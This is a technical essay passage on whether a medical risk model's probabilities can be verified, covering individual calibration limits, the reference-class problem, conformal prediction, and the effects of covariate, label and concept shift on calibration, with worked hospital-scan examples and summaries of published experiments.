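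The hospital might settle for a range instead of an exact figure. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals that contain a new patient's true risk at least 90% of the time, whatever the population. In the coin population the true risk is the outcome, so the interval has to contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. If everyone's risk is 50%, the interval must be at least 90 percentage points wide on average. The minimum is 83 points at a risk of 30% and 10 points at a risk of 2%. More data doesn't lower these minimums. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for medians, which nobody can estimate more accurately than they can predict future outcomes.

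Large individual errors also occur in practice. Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to artificial documents, for which they could calculate the true probability that each belonged to a given topic. The model was almost calibrated, but its probabilities were far from the true ones. The researchers measured calibration with essentially the cutoff error, which can be estimated from a finite sample.

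### Which group does the patient belong to?

Since the hospital can measure frequencies only in groups, a doctor who wants one patient's risk has to choose a group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses Dawid's distinction between two views of individual probability. In the group-to-individual view, we can measure only averages over large enough groups, and an individual's probability has to come from one of those averages. In the individual-to-group view, which is more familiar in machine learning, a model gives each person a probability directly, and a group's probability is the average of its members' probabilities.

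Suppose the patient is a 72-year-old non-smoker and the model gives a 30% probability of disease. Among patients over 70 who were given that probability, 40% had the disease, and among non-smokers who were given it, 20% did. Both frequencies are correct, and the patient belongs to both groups. This is the *reference-class problem*, in which the probability of an event depends on how one classifies the event. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects the frequency interpretation of probability and its main rivals.

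The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has suitable statistics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of Eric, who has jaundice. The probability that he has hepatitis is taken to be the frequency of hepatitis among all patients with jaundice. The rule doesn't settle the case of the 72-year-old, because neither group lies inside the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) uses this situation to state the problem formally.

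Suppose the overlap of the two groups, which is narrower than either, contains only 12 patients, 4 of them with the disease. The 95% interval for the frequency of the disease in the overlap runs from 10% to 65%, so it is compatible with both the 20% and the 40%. Adding family history, exact age and the scan itself narrows the class until only this patient is left, and the frequency is then 0 or 1, as in the coin population.

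*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. That is sound practical advice, but someone still has to choose the sets. For Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, the real difficulty for medicine is deciding which considerations should count. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that anyone who knew the right class for each patient could look up its frequency and would not need calibration within groups.

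*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* is more optimistic about predictions for many people at once, though not about any single prediction. Suppose one model's estimate of disease risk is at least 20 percentage points higher than another's for each of 1,000 patients. The disease frequency among those patients can't match both models' averages, so at least one average is off by 10 points or more, and that model's makers can correct it.

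### Ways around the proof, and what they cost

The coin argument fails if inputs repeat. Scans hardly ever repeat, but short records can. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million different records, and if all were equally common, 10,000 patients would include about 48 matching pairs. In the coin population, two patients with the same record always have the same outcome. If the risk really is 30% for everyone, about 42% of matching pairs, or 20 of the 48, would have different outcomes.

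Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much this helps. With n outcomes and M equally common records, the narrowest possible interval for a patient's risk has a width of the order of

M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

The width can shrink towards zero only if M is much smaller than n², which is possible even when most records are missing from the sample. For a million records and 10,000 patients, the expression is about 0.32, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 410,000 patients. Even then, the interval is for the risk given the twenty answers, not the risk given the scan, and its guarantee holds only on average over patients.

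Another approach is to assume that similar patients have similar risks, which rules out the coin population, where almost identical scans can have opposite outcomes. If there is a known limit on how fast the risk changes with d measurements, the best achievable error with n patients shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), a standard result that Barber cites. Halving the error then takes 8 times as many patients with one measurement and 4,096 times as many with ten. A scan has thousands of pixels, so the assumption helps little without a good summary of the scan.

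*Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) proves the same rate for quantiles of a numerical outcome. Liu and colleagues consider the impossibility results too conservative, and object that the proof by Zhao and colleagues replaces a continuous spread of outcomes with a fixed value for each input. Zhao and colleagues remark in their appendix that a small enough spread would work as well as a fixed value. The objection doesn't apply to the scan model anyway, because its outcomes are yes or no. Liu and colleagues themselves show that estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly without a smoothness assumption.

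The hospital can also replace individuals with a few chosen groups, which takes large numbers of outcomes, as the previous section showed.

Zhao and colleagues propose randomizing the forecasts. Suppose a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg. The model draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.8, and aims to issue a forecast in which 12 is the 80th percentile. With a draw of 0.3, it would aim to put 12 at the 30th percentile. If the model succeeds, the patient's true value lies below the predicted median half the time because of the random draws. How closely the model meets this aim can be verified with a finite sample.

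The method makes forecasts less precise. An extremely wide forecast can meet the condition trivially, and if outcomes vary a lot between patients with the same input, only wide forecasts can. In an experiment on predicting neighbourhood crime rates, models trained this way were usually better calibrated in the worst-off groups but gave less precise forecasts. In a simulated bank, they did worse when customers applied at random and better when customers exploited the bank's errors. Zhao and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so the method is not available for the scan model.

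Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, propose insuring people against wrong forecasts instead of verifying each forecast. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works and loses $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so Alice expects to gain $4. She makes a bet with the forecaster, paying $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it fails. Now she gains $4 either way, even if the forecast was wrong. The forecaster may lose money on Alice's bet, but by learning from past bets it can bring its average loss over many customers close to zero. The scheme requires outcomes that people can observe and compensate with money, so it is poorly suited to harms such as a missed cancer.

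### What per-output checks do measure

A per-output check therefore has to measure something other than calibration. Many checks measure distance from known data, such as a new scan's distance from its nearest neighbours in the reference sample. Suppose the hospital sets aside 999 reference scans, and 9 of them are at least as unusual as the new one. The new scan's score is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. Flagging every scan with a score of 1% or less flags at most 1% of ordinary patients on average. The score measures how rare such a scan is, but not how often patients with such scans are sick.

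Other checks measure disagreement between models. The hospital could train five versions of the model from different random starting points. For one patient they might give 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and for another 5%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 60%. The average is 30% in both cases, but the second patient's figure depends heavily on the random starting point. At least one of the five estimates for that patient must be wrong by 27.5 points or more, because no single risk is closer than that to both 5% and 60%. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because five models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. Similarly, a language model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer all ten times it is asked a question.

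Users can sometimes check the answer itself. A programmer can run code against tests, and a hospital can order a biopsy. This is the most useful check for the decision at hand because it replaces the probability with the outcome. It can't show whether a predicted probability of 30% was right, but it adds one labelled case to the evidence about the model as a whole.

### Split conformal prediction

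*Conformal prediction* gives each new case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The guarantee is distribution-free and holds for any model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With made-up numbers and a target of 80%, the split version works like this:

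1. Fit a model on one part of the data, to predict each patient's fall in blood pressure.
2. Apply it to nine other patients and sort the sizes of its errors, in mmHg: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 13.
3. Multiply 80% by the number of these patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth-smallest error, 9.
4. If the model predicts a fall of 12 for a new patient, report the interval 12 ± 9, or 3 to 21.

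If the new patient comes from the same population, the ten errors (nine old and one new) are equally likely to fall in any order. The new error therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and in that case it is at most 9. For a 95% interval, the hospital needs at least 19 patients in the second step. With only nine, the rule would use the tenth-smallest old error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite.

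Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly, although the intervals are then wide. A valid interval therefore isn't evidence that the model is good. In this simple version, every patient gets the same margin of 9, so the interval doesn't show which patients' predictions are less reliable.

The 80% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues note that a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall, if they are right often enough for older patients. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a 5% error rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women. Making predictions as precise as possible can increase these differences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the most precise rule with 90% average coverage is always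 right for the 90% of inputs with the least variable outcomes and always wrong for the rest.

The guarantee also averages over all the samples of held-out patients that could have been drawn, but a hospital has only one. Vovk shows that with n held-out patients, the true error rate has a 95% chance of being at most √(ln 20 / 2n) above the target, which is 3.9 percentage points for n = 1,000.

A guarantee for each individual patient faces the same obstacle as individual calibration. Vovk proves that a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every input, for every population, must include each possible label at least 95% of the time at inputs that never repeat. For the scan model, nearly every set would have to be "disease or healthy". For numerical outcomes, the intervals would usually have to be infinite.

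Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An ordinary 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all its errors fall in a single group of that size, the group's error rate is 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for chosen groups or labels among the partial ways around the limits. In Vovk's version, the hospital runs the procedure separately in each category, so each category needs its own held-out patients.

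For yes-or-no outcomes, the hospital can score each label by how little probability the model gives it. Suppose the held-out patients yield the rule "include every label with a probability of at least 20%". If the model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease, the set contains only "healthy". If it gives a 30% chance, the set contains both labels, and the system can reasonably *abstain*, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a doctor.

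The error rate among the remaining answers can be much higher than the target, because a set with both labels is never wrong and all the errors fall on the other patients. If 60% of patients get both labels and the overall error rate is 5%, the error rate among the other 40% is 12.5%. A doctor who acts only on the clear answers needs to know the 12.5% figure.

### Is it enough to flag unusual inputs?

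A scan can be unusual and still get a well-calibrated probability, or be ordinary and get a miscalibrated one. If the unusual scans were always the ones with bad probabilities, the system could flag those, rely on the offline study for the rest, and skip verifying individual probabilities.

| Scan | Probabilities still match frequencies | Probabilities no longer match |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | An adult scan from the usual clinic | The same scan after pathologists broaden the definition of the disease |
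| Looks unusual | A scan with a new border that the model ignores | A child's scan in a model built for adults |

A check that compares whole images may raise a false alarm on every scan from a new machine that adds a border, even though the model's probabilities are as good as before. In the extreme case, a model that gives every patient a 25% chance of disease stays perfectly calibrated on even very unusual scans, as long as a quarter of those patients have the disease.

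The familiar scans are more dangerous because nothing flags them. When pathologists broaden the definition, the images don't change, so no score based on the image can detect the change. The same happens when a model trained in the specialist clinic moves to the screening programme. Its probabilities for scans with the shadow become far too high, although each of those scans looks ordinary.

It is still reasonable for the system to abstain when a case is flagged, but abstaining changes which patients receive predictions. Suppose that half of the patients given a predicted risk of 30% have familiar scans and a true risk of 20%, while the other half have unusual scans and a true risk of 40%. The model is calibrated at 30% across the whole group. If the system passes the patients with unusual scans to doctors, the remaining patients have a true risk of 20% but are still given 30%. The hospital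 should therefore run the offline study with the check switched on and measure calibration only on the cases that get through.

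## What does distribution shift do to an offline result?

An offline study measures calibration on the reference distribution P, whether or not a per-output check is running. Patients who arrive later come from a different distribution, Q. Whether the result still holds for them depends on how Q differs from P, because covariate shift, label shift and concept shift harm calibration in different ways.

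### More scans from an older machine

Suppose that half the patients who get an 80% probability of disease had their scan on a new machine and half on an old one. The new machine's images are sharper, and 95% of its patients in this band have the disease, compared with 65% of the old machine's. The average is 80%, so the model is calibrated at this value. If the new machine then spends months under repair and the old one's share of these patients grows to 80%, the frequency of disease among them becomes

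0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%.

This covariate shift has left the model's 80% nine points too high.

With only these two groups, the 80% can never be more than 15 points off, because the frequency is always a weighted average of 95% and 65%. In general, the limit depends on how widely the true risks vary among patients who get the same probability, and the hospital knows this only for groups it has examined. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, give an artificial example with a large effect. They recalibrated a small neural network on data from one distribution and applied it to another, where each input had the same chance of a positive outcome as before. Among cases given a probability of 70–80%, 70–80% were positive in the original data and nearly all were positive in the new data.

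### When does calibration survive covariate shift?

A second model gives 95% to the new machine's patients and 65% to the old machine's. It is also perfectly calibrated, and it stays that way whatever share of patients comes from each machine. Both models have an ECE of zero for these patients in the offline study, so the ECE cannot show which model will stay calibrated after the repair.

The second model survives because it gives each patient the true risk. Write π(X) for the true chance of disease given the input, as before. If f(X) = π(X), then for any Q that differs from P only by covariate shift,

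E_Q[Y | f(X)] = E_Q[π(X) | f(X)] = E_Q[f(X) | f(X)] = f(X).

The first equality holds because covariate shift does not change each scan's chance of disease, π(X). Pampari and Ermon state the same condition in words, saying that a classifier that had learned the true relationship would be calibrated on both distributions.

The condition f(X) = π(X) is also necessary for a model to stay calibrated under every covariate shift. If a model gives 80% to a sizeable set of patients whose true risk is 65%, its predictions will be 15 points too high at a hospital that receives only those patients. But this condition is individual calibration, which no test can verify when scans never repeat, so an offline study can't establish that a model will stay calibrated under all covariate shifts.

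It is easier to protect calibration against particular shifts. If the model is calibrated separately on each machine's patients, it stays calibrated when the share of patients from each machine changes, as long as the mix of patients on each machine stays the same. Multicalibration extends this protection to every group on a specified list. A calibrated model also stays calibrated if a shift changes only how many patients get each predicted probability, and not the mix of patients who get it.

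When a shift makes the offline result wrong, the hospital can sometimes correct it before new biopsies arrive, by weighting each patient in the offline study by how much more or less common such patients have become. Say the study's 80% band had 500 patients from each machine, and 475 of those from the new machine and 325 of those from the old one had the disease. Each patient from the new machine counts as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 patients, and each from the old machine counts as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted frequency is (0.4 × 475 + 1.6 × 325)/1,000, which is the correct 71%.

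Pampari and Ermon use such weights to recalibrate a model for the new distribution. The true weights are unknown for real images, so they estimate them with a second classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. They tested this on a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits and applied to another. Ordinary temperature scaling left the network miscalibrated, while the weighted version worked nearly as well as recalibrating with labels from the new collection.

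Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the 1,000 weighted outcomes give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones. The standard formula for this number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had been scanned on the old machine and its share then grew to 80%, each of those ten would count 80 times, and the sample would be only as precise as about 16 unweighted outcomes. If none had been scanned on it, weighting could not make up for the missing patients. The method also gives a wrong answer if the chance of disease for a given scan has changed.

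### More disease

Suppose a label shift raises the disease rate from 10% to 30%, and a calibrated model gives some patients a 50% probability of disease.

Suppose that before the shift, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model gives a probability of 50% to 18 of those 100 and to 18 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of these 36 patients have the disease, so the model is calibrated at 50%. It gives that probability to 18% of diseased patients and 2% of healthy ones. Label shift doesn't change these two percentages, because it doesn't change what the scans of either group look like. After the shift, 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model gives 50% to 54 of those 300 and to 14 of the 700 healthy patients. The frequency of disease among patients given 50% is now 54/68, or about 79%.

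The same reasoning gives a general correction. Let a be the share of diseased patients who get the probability v, and b the share of healthy patients who do. If the disease rate is p, the odds of disease among patients given v are

a p / ( b (1 − p) ).

When the rate changes to q, the odds become a q / ( b (1 − q) ). The ratio a/b cancels when one is divided by the other, so

new odds = old odds × [ q/(1 − q) ] / [ p/(1 − p) ].

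For a calibrated model, the old odds are v/(1 − v). A rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by (3/7)/(1/9), or about 3.86.

| Probability given | Frequency after the shift | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| 50% | 79% | 29 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |

Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is now too low. Even a model that gave each patient the true risk is now miscalibrated, although it would have stayed calibrated under any covariate shift. But correcting the probabilities requires only one new number, the disease rate. If 30 of the next 100 patients have the disease, the rate lies between about 21% and 39%, and the corrected probability for patients originally given 50% lies between about 71% and 85%. That range is still wide, but remeasuring the frequency in every probability band would take thousands of outcomes.

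The correction can introduce a large error when disease has become more common for a different reason. Suppose the rate has risen from 10% to 30% because the hospital now scans more old people, and the model uses both the scan and the patient's age and gets each risk right. This is a covariate shift, so a prediction of 50% is still correct, and changing it to 79% would make it wrong. The rise in the rate fits either explanation, but biopsies from 100 patients given 50% would usually show which is right. They would find about 50 cases if this is a covariate shift and about 79 if the correction is needed.

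The correction can also be wrong when the disease looks different. A screening programme finds more early tumours than a specialist clinic does, and early tumours may cast fainter shadows. The model then gives each probability to a different share of diseased patients, so the ratio a/b no longer cancels.

### The same scans, different outcomes

In the earlier example of concept shift, pathologists broadened their definition of the disease. The scans had not changed, but among patients to whom the model gave a 30% probability of disease, the frequency rose from 30% to 40%. One in seven of the patients in this group who would have tested negative under the old definition now test positive.

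If the new definition covered one in seven formerly negative patients at every predicted probability, the disease frequency would be about 23% among patients given 10% and about 83% among those given 80%. But the definition might add only patients with a certain kind of lesion, most of whom had been given 5%. Under covariate shift, the new frequency is a weighted average of existing risks, and under label shift it follows from the disease rate. Under concept shift, no general formula links the old frequencies to the new ones, and the frequency at any probability can move anywhere between 0 and 1.

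A hospital can also cause this problem by scoring a model against one kind of outcome and using it to predict another. Suppose 70% of pathologists would see disease on a certain kind of slide. A large panel that decides by majority will call every such slide diseased, so a model calibrated against the panel should give each one a 100% probability of disease. In daily practice, one pathologist reads each slide and reports disease 70% of the time.

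*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect on two collections with many human labels per item. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full distribution of human labels, then scored both against the full distribution on items held back from the second fit. The temperature from single labels did worse in all nine combinations of model and data. The average difference in Brier score was only 0.003 for photographs, but 0.079 for sentence pairs.

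Some difference was expected, because the second temperature was chosen to minimize the same score on similar items. The size of the difference for sentences is more informative, but it has at least two causes. ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous sentence pairs, which are harder than usual. On one part of it, the ECE of the language model DistilBERT against the most popular label was 24.1% with the first temperature and 4.1% with the second. The first temperature therefore left the model poorly calibrated on these items even when measured against single labels, which suggests that a shift in the inputs explains part of the result. For photographs, where the two temperatures gave nearly the same ECE against single labels, human disagreement had a small effect.

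### A few new patients among many old ones

Often only a small part of the traffic changes. Suppose a share e of the patients come from an arbitrary new distribution N, while the rest still come from P. The offline study still gives a bound on the overall ECE.

For each probability v that the model gives, let p_v be the share of old patients who get it and g_v the gap between their disease frequency and v. Let n_v and h_v be the same quantities for the new patients. The contribution of v to the overall ECE is

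| (1 − e) p_v g_v + e n_v h_v | ≤ (1 − e) p_v |g_v| + e n_v |h_v|.

Adding this up over all values of v gives

ECE(f, Q) ≤ (1 − e) ECE(f, P) + e ECE(f, N) ≤ (1 − e) ECE(f, P) + e.

The last step uses only the fact that no gap can exceed 1. If the old ECE is 3% and 5% of the patients are new, the overall ECE is at most 0.95 × 3% + 5%, or 7.85%. With 1% new patients the bound is about 4%, and with 20% it is 22.4%. The same derivation works for binned ECE and for cutoff error, so the hospital can start from a measure it can establish with a finite sample. The hospital also needs to know e, or at least an upper limit on it.

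The offline study gives no bound below 100% on the calibration error for the new patients themselves. Suppose the new 5% are children, and the model gives each of them a 90% chance of disease although none of them has it. Their error is 90 points, yet the overall ECE is at most 7.35%. The overall ECE can even fall. Suppose 77% of the old patients given an 80% chance have the disease. If new patients who all have it then make up 5% of that group, the frequency rises to 78.15%. The group's gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.85, although the new patients' probability is 20 points too low.

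### What happened to image classifiers

These examples don't show how much harm shifts usually do. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison. They damaged photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its inputs with random values. The table shows the median ECE over all the damaged versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets.

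| Data | Network as trained | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 12.7% (28.8%) | 4.9% (18.0%) | 3.7% (11.0%) |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 3.2% (5.3%) |
| Criteo (advertisements) | 9.7% (13.5%) | 11.3% (14.9%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. Ensembles did much better than single networks on photographs, and five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged data still helped on photographs, though less as the damage grew, and it made calibration worse on advertisements. The ensemble's advantage in ECE also disappeared on advertisements.

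Researchers can vary the strength of artificial damage, but hospitals more often face new machines and new populations. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied such shifts in eight tasks. In one, they tested models trained on tissue slides from three hospitals on differently stained slides from two others. In another, they tested models trained on eye photographs from the United States on photographs from India and France, where the equipment ranged from high-quality scanners to mobile phones. Other tasks changed the mammography machine, the chest X-ray collection or the location of wildlife cameras. Several combined new equipment with a different frequency of disease, mixing the kinds of shift described above.

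On each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six network architectures from scratch and fine-tuned at least four *foundation models*, large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They used five training methods for each, which made 420 models. They then applied ten recalibration methods and compared the ECE and Brier score on the reference and shifted data.

The fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than the networks trained from scratch. Comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining showed that the gain came from pretraining, not network size. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever recalibration method was used. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

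Roschewitz and colleagues show most of their ECE values only in plots, but they state the size of the reduction for one training method, which combines two techniques that discourage a network from becoming too confident. On two of the tasks, both with shifts between subgroups of a category, its ECE was 50% lower than that of ordinary training. Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, this method had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

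For single models, the most effective recalibration method under shift added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. There was about one texture photograph for every ten real examples, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

On five of the eight tasks, methods that lowered the ECE under shift tended to raise it on the reference data. With temperature scaling, this happens because texture photographs raise the fitted temperature, and the same temperature applies to both distributions. Suppose a yes-or-no model gives a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time on reference data, but only 75% of the time under shift. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 75%, which is correct under shift but 15 points too low on the reference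 data.

Ensembles involve a similar choice. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave lower errors under shift, while recalibrating the average gave lower errors on the reference data in most tasks. This is probably because the members' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images, so averaging lowers confidence where it needs to be lower. Averaging also lowers confidence somewhat on ordinary images, and recalibrating afterwards on reference data corrects this. Adding the texture photographs to an ensemble's calibration data often made calibration worse, perhaps because the ensemble's confidence was already low enough.

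A hospital that chooses a method by its ECE on the reference distribution will therefore tend to reject some of the methods that are best calibrated on other distributions. If the hospital expects shifts, accepting a few points of underconfidence in the offline study may be reasonable.

### Does good calibration before a shift predict good calibration after it?

In theory it need not, as the two models for the old and new scanners showed. Experimental results are mixed, partly because the experiments compare different things.

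Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty with largely the same network, and concluded that better calibration on reference data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models from 16 families, with different architectures, and found instead that the models best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions, including new photographs, drawings and damaged images. More accurate models also tended to be better calibrated under shift.

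Distribution shift lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of some newer image networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older network was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

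The newer networks' ECE fell under shift because two errors partly cancelled: the networks were underconfident to begin with, and a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. The same shift makes an overconfident model's calibration worse, so a falling ECE is weak evidence that a model copes well with shift. Recalibrating one newer network, EVA, on ordinary photographs removed its underconfidence, and its ECE on severely damaged images was then higher than without recalibration. With temperature scaling, the difference was 3.4 points at the strongest level of damage. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two of the newer networks on images of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error as they damaged the images, which is the usual pattern.

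In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether the ranking holds under shift. They took 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and added the same simple classifier to each. They ranked the encoders by ECE on clean satellite and aerial images, then again after adding artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur at five levels. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

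The ranking of encoders by ECE on clean images had a tau of 0.07 with their ranking on images with clouds at the third level. An encoder that was better calibrated than another on clean images was also better calibrated under cloud only about 53.5% of the time, barely above chance. The ranking by accuracy changed less, with a tau of 0.39.

This result is weaker evidence against offline rankings than it looks. The clean ECEs were close together, averaging between 3.4% and 3.9% in the main groups of encoders, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. Chance may well account for part of the clean ranking, and that part would not predict anything. Minderer and colleagues compared models that differed much more, from an early network to the best of 2021, and large differences are more likely to persist under shift. The clouds were also severe, cutting average accuracy from 84%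 to 34%. With 16 encoders, any single value of tau is also very uncertain.

Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though. In a related task, labeling every pixel of an image, tau was about 0.57 at the mildest level of sensor noise and close to zero from the second level on. The ranking on clean images therefore contained information about slightly degraded images, which a stronger shift removed.

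Lehmann and colleagues also found limits to remedies that had worked elsewhere. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0% under third-level cloud, compared with 24.1% for encoders trained on everyday photographs, so earlier training on similar images gave no protection. Temperature scaling barely changed either figure, and ensembles helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

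Calibration under another shift of the same kind was a better predictor of calibration under shift. Tau between the third and fifth levels of cloud was 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of encoders had the same order at both levels. A hospital that plans to move its model to new sites would probably learn more by spending part of its biopsy budget on patients from another hospital, or on scans from an older machine, than by adding the same number of patients to its original sample.

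## What can a monitor tell before the outcomes are known?

An offline study covers only the shifts its designers thought of, even if it includes patients from another hospital. During the six weeks before a biopsy result arrives, a monitor can compare the new scans and probabilities with those from the offline study, where the outcomes are known. It can detect a change in the inputs this way, but the effect on calibration depends on the kind of shift, which it usually can't identify from the inputs alone.

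### Two explanations for the same scans

In the specialist clinic from the first section, half the patients have the disease. A shadow appears on 80% of scans from diseased patients and 20% of scans from healthy ones, so half of all scans show it. A model that uses only the shadow predicts an 80% chance of disease when the shadow is present and a 20% chance when it is absent, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

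Some months later, 68% of scans show the shadow. Local doctors may now be taking a quick X-ray first and referring more of the patients whose X-ray shows the shadow. This would be covariate shift, because the referral depends only on the image and the chance of disease for a given scan stays the same. Alternatively, doctors may now be referring patients after a blood test that responds to the disease but is otherwise unrelated to the shadow. More of the patients would then be sick, but the scans of sick patients would look as they did before, so this would be label shift.

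Under label shift, the new disease rate q satisfies 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. Of every 100 patients, 80 are sick and 20 are healthy. The shadow appears in 64 of the sick patients and 4 of the healthy ones. A patient with the shadow therefore has a 64 in 68 chance of disease, or 94%, and a patient without it has a 16 in 32 chance, or 50%.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
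| Scans with the shadow | 68% | 68% |
| Average reported probability | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Disease among patients given 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Disease among patients given 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Disease among all patients | 60.8% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

Without biopsies, a monitor has only the scans and the reported probabilities. These are the same in both columns, so any score or alarm computed from them must be too. A monitor that raises an alarm under label shift will therefore raise it just as often under covariate shift, when the model is still perfectly calibrated.

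In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for accuracy. They assume perfect knowledge of the reference distribution and of the new inputs, so a larger sample would not help. Even then, one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each outcome for each input.

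Suppose two different sets of chances both fit the data. A classifier that predicts "disease" wherever the first set gives a higher chance of disease than the second, and "healthy" everywhere else, is more accurate if the first set is true than if the second is. The data therefore can't determine the classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor, and that every method relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

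The two answers can be the same for a particular classifier. If the clinic's model predicts disease whenever the shadow is present, it is right for 80% of patients in both columns of the table. An estimate of 80% accuracy would be correct either way, even though under label shift half the patients the model classifies as healthy are sick.

Concept shift allows even more possibilities. The disease might now be absent from everyone with the shadow and present in everyone without it, which would put the ECE at 0.8. The inputs need not change at all. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a set of label-free measures on data where only the chance of the outcome given the input had changed, and found that every measure stayed exactly the same in every time window.

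False alerts can also make weaker signals hard to detect. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. One monitor tested 22 features at each step, so it raised a few alerts by chance even before the drift began.

The hospital therefore has to choose an assumption using knowledge from outside the data. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) links the choice to cause and effect. Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease that causes symptoms becomes more common in flu season. Covariate shift suits cases where the inputs cause the outcome. The scan model uses both kinds of input, since age contributes to the disease and the disease produces the shadow. *The Label Complexity of Useful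 Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating the assumed relation before deployment, and collecting labelled data from the new distribution if there is no good reason to assume one.

### Weighting the old outcomes

If the hospital assumes covariate shift, it can estimate calibration on the new patients by reweighting the old ones. The previous section did this for two scanners whose shares were known. For inputs in general, the weight is the ratio of the new density to the old, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and for any quantity l that depends on an input and its outcome,

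E_Q[ l(X, Y) ] = E_P[ w(X) l(X, Y) ].

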